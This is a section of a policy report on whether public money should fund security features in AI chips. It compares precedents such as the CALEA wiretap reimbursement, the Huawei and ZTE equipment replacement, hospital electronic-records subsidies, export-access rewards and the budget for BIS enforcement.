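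## Public money: reimbursement, subsidies and purchase commitments

The companies behind Caliptra fund their shared design themselves. In other industries, the US government has paid companies to make telephone networks easier to wiretap, replace Chinese network equipment and computerise hospital records. Proposals for AI chips include research grants and a larger enforcement budget, but the most developed proposals would reward chip designers with access to export markets instead of money.

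### Wiretaps on old telephone equipment

As telephone networks went digital, police found it harder to tap calls. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for altering equipment installed by 1 January 1995, but carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves.

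The law treated an old telephone switch as compliant until the government agreed to pay for altering it. A carrier that did nothing broke no rule, so it had little reason to act before the FBI, which ran the programme, made an offer.

The FBI spent most of the money on software licences, which it bought for the whole country from the companies that made the switches. It expected volume discounts. Carriers got the software free for both old and new switches. By 2006 the FBI had spent over $450 million, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2006). But the licences did not cover the work of activating the software, and the FBI estimated that carriers had activated it on only 10 to 20 percent of landline switches.

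Four landline carriers gave the auditors separate figures for their old and new switches.

| Carrier | Older switches ready for wiretaps | Newer switches ready for wiretaps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 1,900 | 300 of 300 |
| B | 634 of 634 | 113 of 113 |
| D | 989 of 1,311 | 380 of 380 |
| E | 1 of 290 | 222 of 222 |

Carriers had prepared all of the switches they had to pay for themselves, but only 39 percent of those the government had promised to pay for. Carriers A, D and E said they were waiting for reimbursement. Some old switches may also have been harder to upgrade, though carrier B upgraded all of its old ones. The carriers reported these figures themselves, and they are much better than the FBI's national estimate. Nobody knew the true rate, because carriers had no duty to report it.

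Activating the software cost far less than buying it. The FBI agreed to pay Verizon $2.9 million for 1,158 switches and BellSouth $1.6 million for 667, or roughly $2,500 per switch. At that price, the $45 million left in the fund could have activated 18,000 more switches. But another carrier first asked for $170 million, which the FBI called completely unjustified. Congress took back more than $40 million in 2007, which ended plans for further agreements, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008).

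The auditors blamed most of the delay on a dispute over what the switches had to do. In December 1997, the telephone industry published a technical standard that left out capabilities the FBI wanted. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reported that by March 1998, more than three years after the law passed, carriers had not modified any equipment and the FBI had not paid them anything. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, ordered them to add six of the nine disputed capabilities. The industry went to court, and the FCC did not settle the matter until 2002. The FCC also repeatedly extended the carriers' deadlines. By 2006, almost 90 percent of wiretaps were on wireless networks, and the auditors questioned whether activating the remaining landline switches was still worth the money.

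They also could not tell whether the FBI had paid reasonable prices. The switch maker Nortel did not disclose what its software had cost to develop, and the FBI did not test the upgraded switches but accepted Verizon's and BellSouth's word that they worked.

In a survey that the FBI began in December 2005, carriers reported that 1,530 of 3,858 switches could not produce a proper wiretap. Of these, 169 lacked the software, and 151 had software that the carriers had not activated. On the other 1,210, about four fifths of the failures, the software was active, but the carriers had not trained their staff to use it or had not otherwise made it available to the police.

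A government that wanted to update AI chips already in use could easily repeat the mistake made with old equipment. If it promised to pay for the updates and treated the chips as compliant in the meantime, their owners would delay updating and ask for more money. It could instead offer a fixed sum per chip and set a deadline for the update that applied whether or not the owner claimed the money.

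### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

In the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, Congress promised to reimburse carriers for replacing equipment that the government considered a security risk. Most of the carriers were small, and the equipment came mainly from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The FCC approved $4.98 billion in estimated costs, but Congress had appropriated only $1.9 billion, or 38 percent of the approved amount, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

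By January 2024 only five carriers had finished. Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, warned in a letter that almost 40 percent of the carriers could not afford to replace their equipment without more money. Several might have to shut down, which could leave some areas without service, according to techyes. A carrier facing a $10 million job with only $3.8 million guaranteed had good reason not to start, since it could be left with a half-replaced network.

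In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. The next spring, the FCC raised the small carriers' allocations to their full approved costs and gave them until 8 May 2026 to finish. By mid-June 2026 carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects (42 percent) as complete, compared with 13 in December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The December figure may be too low, because carriers that had finished before the new money arrived had to certify their work again. The FCC extended the deadline for 26 carriers in May and four more in June, according to Neenan's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026).

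Carriers still faced other obstacles after the programme was fully funded. In the latest status reports, 35 percent of carriers had trouble getting replacement equipment, about twice the share six months earlier. Others lacked workers or permits, or had lost time to bad weather. Equipment prices had also risen since the carriers first estimated their costs, so the delay probably made the programme more expensive.

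By the end of May 2026, the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress's first appropriation. Carriers file claims after they incur costs, so approved claims lag behind the work done, and some carriers had presumably used up their own share of the first appropriation. Still, the low total suggests that uncertainty about later payments delayed work well before the fund ran out.

The FCC has controlled this money more tightly than the FBI controlled its own. The accounting firm Ernst & Young helps the FCC check invoices against a catalogue of normal prices, and the agency reports that less than 0.1 percent of payments were improper. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors into two premises. A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation must repay everything it was paid, which is a much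 bigger threat than the fine for a company that has received $5 million.

### Paying hospitals to adopt electronic records

American hospitals provide the best test of whether subsidies increase adoption, because Congress subsidized general hospitals but not other kinds, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. From 2011, the government paid general hospitals that adopted certified electronic health records and used them in specified ways.

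Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones between 2008 and 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Before the payments, the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year. Afterwards it grew by 14.2 points a year, as University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports. At ineligible hospitals, growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up by as much as the ineligible ones did, the programme added

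(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 percentage points a year.

That assumption is questionable because new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, and the eligible hospitals were further along in adopting electronic records when the payments began. From 2015, the law also cut Medicare payments to eligible hospitals that had not adopted these records, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the subsidy and the threatened penalty. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain without the programme.

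The programme was also expensive, because the government paid hospitals that would have bought the systems anyway. It spent about $21 billion on hospitals, or $4.9 million for each eligible one. If it raised adoption by 7.8 percentage points a year for five years, or 39 points in all, each additional adopter cost about $12.6 million.

Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues (2015), in *Investment subsidies and the adoption of electronic medical records in hospitals*, found a smaller effect. They estimated that adoption among independent hospitals, which grew from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011, would have reached 67 percent without the programme. By that estimate, each additional adopter cost $48 million, and adoption would have reached 77 percent by 2013 anyway. The two studies cover different hospitals and periods, so the true cost is uncertain, but both imply that much of the money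 did not change what hospitals did.

The subsidy also made certification valuable, because hospitals and doctors could claim the money only for certified software. In 2017 the software company eClinicalWorks and some of its staff agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that the company had cheated on the certification test, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*. The software was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a complete database, but the government alleged that the company had typed in only the 16 codes the test required. The settlement did not establish liability.

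A doctor who bought the software could not easily have spotted this. A software technician who had worked for New York City's government brought the lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the proceeds. He received about $30 million. When a company accepts public money, outsiders and its own staff therefore have a strong reason to report cheating, which may be a better safeguard than a fixed test the company can prepare for.

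### Export access as a reward

Governments can also encourage a new product, such as a vaccine, by promising to buy it before anyone has developed it. Under this kind of promise, called an *advance market commitment*, the government pays only if the product works. Such a commitment would be a weak incentive for Nvidia, because a promise to buy $1 billion of secure AI chips would amount to less than 1 percent of the company's data-centre revenue last quarter.

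*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adapted the idea to offer access to foreign markets, which Nvidia wants more. Under an "advance export market commitment", the Commerce Department would promise chip designers this access if they built specified security features into their chips. It could promise, for instance, not to extend export controls to new countries, or to relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. The government would spend almost nothing, but it would bear the security risk if the features failed.

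Burga turned this into draft rules in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. At the time, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 each year without a licence. Burga would have cut the limit to 200 in countries where smuggling was a particular concern, and kept it at 1,700 for chips with certified security. At Burga's price of $25,000 per chip, certification would be worth up to $37.5 million in extra sales per customer per year. The designer would have to prove that its mechanism worked, and BIS could withdraw the certificate if it didn't.

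Encryption is a precedent. Since 2016, BIS has exempted sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypt it to a high standard, and Burga notes that all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard. But customers wanted strong encryption anyway. Few will want a chip that reports its location, so adoption would depend more on the reward.

The value of the reward also depends on supply. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, access to another market adds little to its revenue, though it may matter for later sales. The reward would be worth most to a designer with spare chips, but that designer is also the least likely to have $50 million for security engineering.

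Companies also have reason to doubt that such a promise would last. In October 2023 BIS asked for ideas on exempting chips whose hardware could limit the training of large AI models. In January 2025 it issued a rule offering some data-centre companies easier access to chips if they could verify that the chips had not left the country. Four months later the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, which had also created the 1,700-chip allowance that Burga wanted to amend. The January 2026 licence terms for H200-class chips do offer access in exchange for security, but they require laboratory tests and guarded buildings instead of a new mechanism in the chip. None of these measures is the lasting commitment that CNAS proposed.

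### Public research

Some security features need more research before any regulator could require them. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommended funding this research through bodies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. An earlier CNAS report suggested hiring university and commercial laboratories to develop tamper-proof enclosures, and offering a public prize for finding security flaws in today's chips. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, could support similar work.

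American budgets have mostly moved toward cuts. CNAS also wanted a research programme from Natcast, the nonprofit that ran the National Semiconductor Technology Center, but the Commerce Department cut off Natcast's funding in 2025. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give NIST $1.3 billion, about 30 percent less than in 2026. NIST might still fund chip security, but it would have to take the money from other work.

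### The enforcement budget

The same House bill would nearly double BIS's budget, from $235 million to $450 million, as the administration requested. Most of the increase would go to enforcement, according to the agency head's testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

| BIS enforcement | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
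| Officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |

On 12 November 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' draft *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposed a little less, $414.2 million for the whole agency. The draft was still awaiting a vote, although the fiscal year had begun on 1 October. Both chambers' plans would pay for a large expansion, so this is the proposal closest to being carried out.

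BIS may struggle to hire so quickly. Its funding last doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose only from 403 to 585, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million the year before and more than the entire enforcement budget it wants for 2027. But revenue from fines depends on a few large cases against rich companies, such as the $95 million penalty against the chip-design software company Cadence and the $252 million settlement with the equipment maker Applied Materials. A shell company in Malaysia that has already resold its chips will rarely pay anything.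 And if the new agents deter smuggling, as they should, there will be fewer violations to fine.

Taxpayers fund BIS because American law forbids it to charge for licence applications. If Congress changed that, exporters could easily cover the full $450 million cost, which is about 0.1 percent of what Nvidia would earn from data centres in a year at its latest quarterly rate. Fees would also give the agency a steadier income, though BIS might then be tempted to keep the number of applications high.

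A bigger enforcement budget would not lower companies' compliance costs. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) notes that BIS has been emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry. Spending some of the new money on answering exporters' questions would especially help small resellers, which can't afford specialist lawyers.

### Should taxpayers pay profitable chipmakers?

Nvidia's profit margins are high enough that it doesn't need help paying for a location check. A subsidy would be justified only if it produced security that companies would not otherwise provide and that the government could not sensibly require.

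A payment for every secure chip fails this test. At $50 per chip, subsidising five million chips would cost $250 million. If the law already required the mechanism, the subsidy would not change the chips, and it would not lower their price while factories are sold out. The hospital programme at least sped up adoption among buyers who were free to refuse, but a chip designer that needs an export licence has no such choice.

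The case for publicly funding research is much stronger. A company that developed a good tamper-proof enclosure would pay the full cost, while its rivals could learn from the design and much of the benefit would go to governments trying to verify one another's promises. Congress could instead order designers to invent one, as it ordered carmakers to develop cleaner cars in 1970. But carmakers had a target measured in grams of pollutant per mile, and no comparable measure exists for how well an enclosure resists a foreign intelligence agency. Public money could pay to develop that measure as well as the first designs. In return, the government should require researchers to share the results with every designer.

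For chips already in use, the need for public money depends on whether the update requires new hardware. Nvidia can surely pay for a firmware update itself, but new hardware would burden the chips' owners. Suppose a replacement network card costs $3,000 installed and serves eight chips. Fitting cards for 100,000 chips would then cost $37.5 million, a modest sum for a government. But many of the owners would be foreign neoclouds, and Congress may not want to subsidize them. It could instead let BIS make the card a condition of their next chip purchase.

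Any such programme would have to move faster than earlier ones. More than five years after Congress first funded the replacement of Huawei and ZTE equipment, carriers had finished fewer than half of the projects. AI chips become obsolete quickly, so at that pace the government would be paying to upgrade chips that their owners were about to replace.
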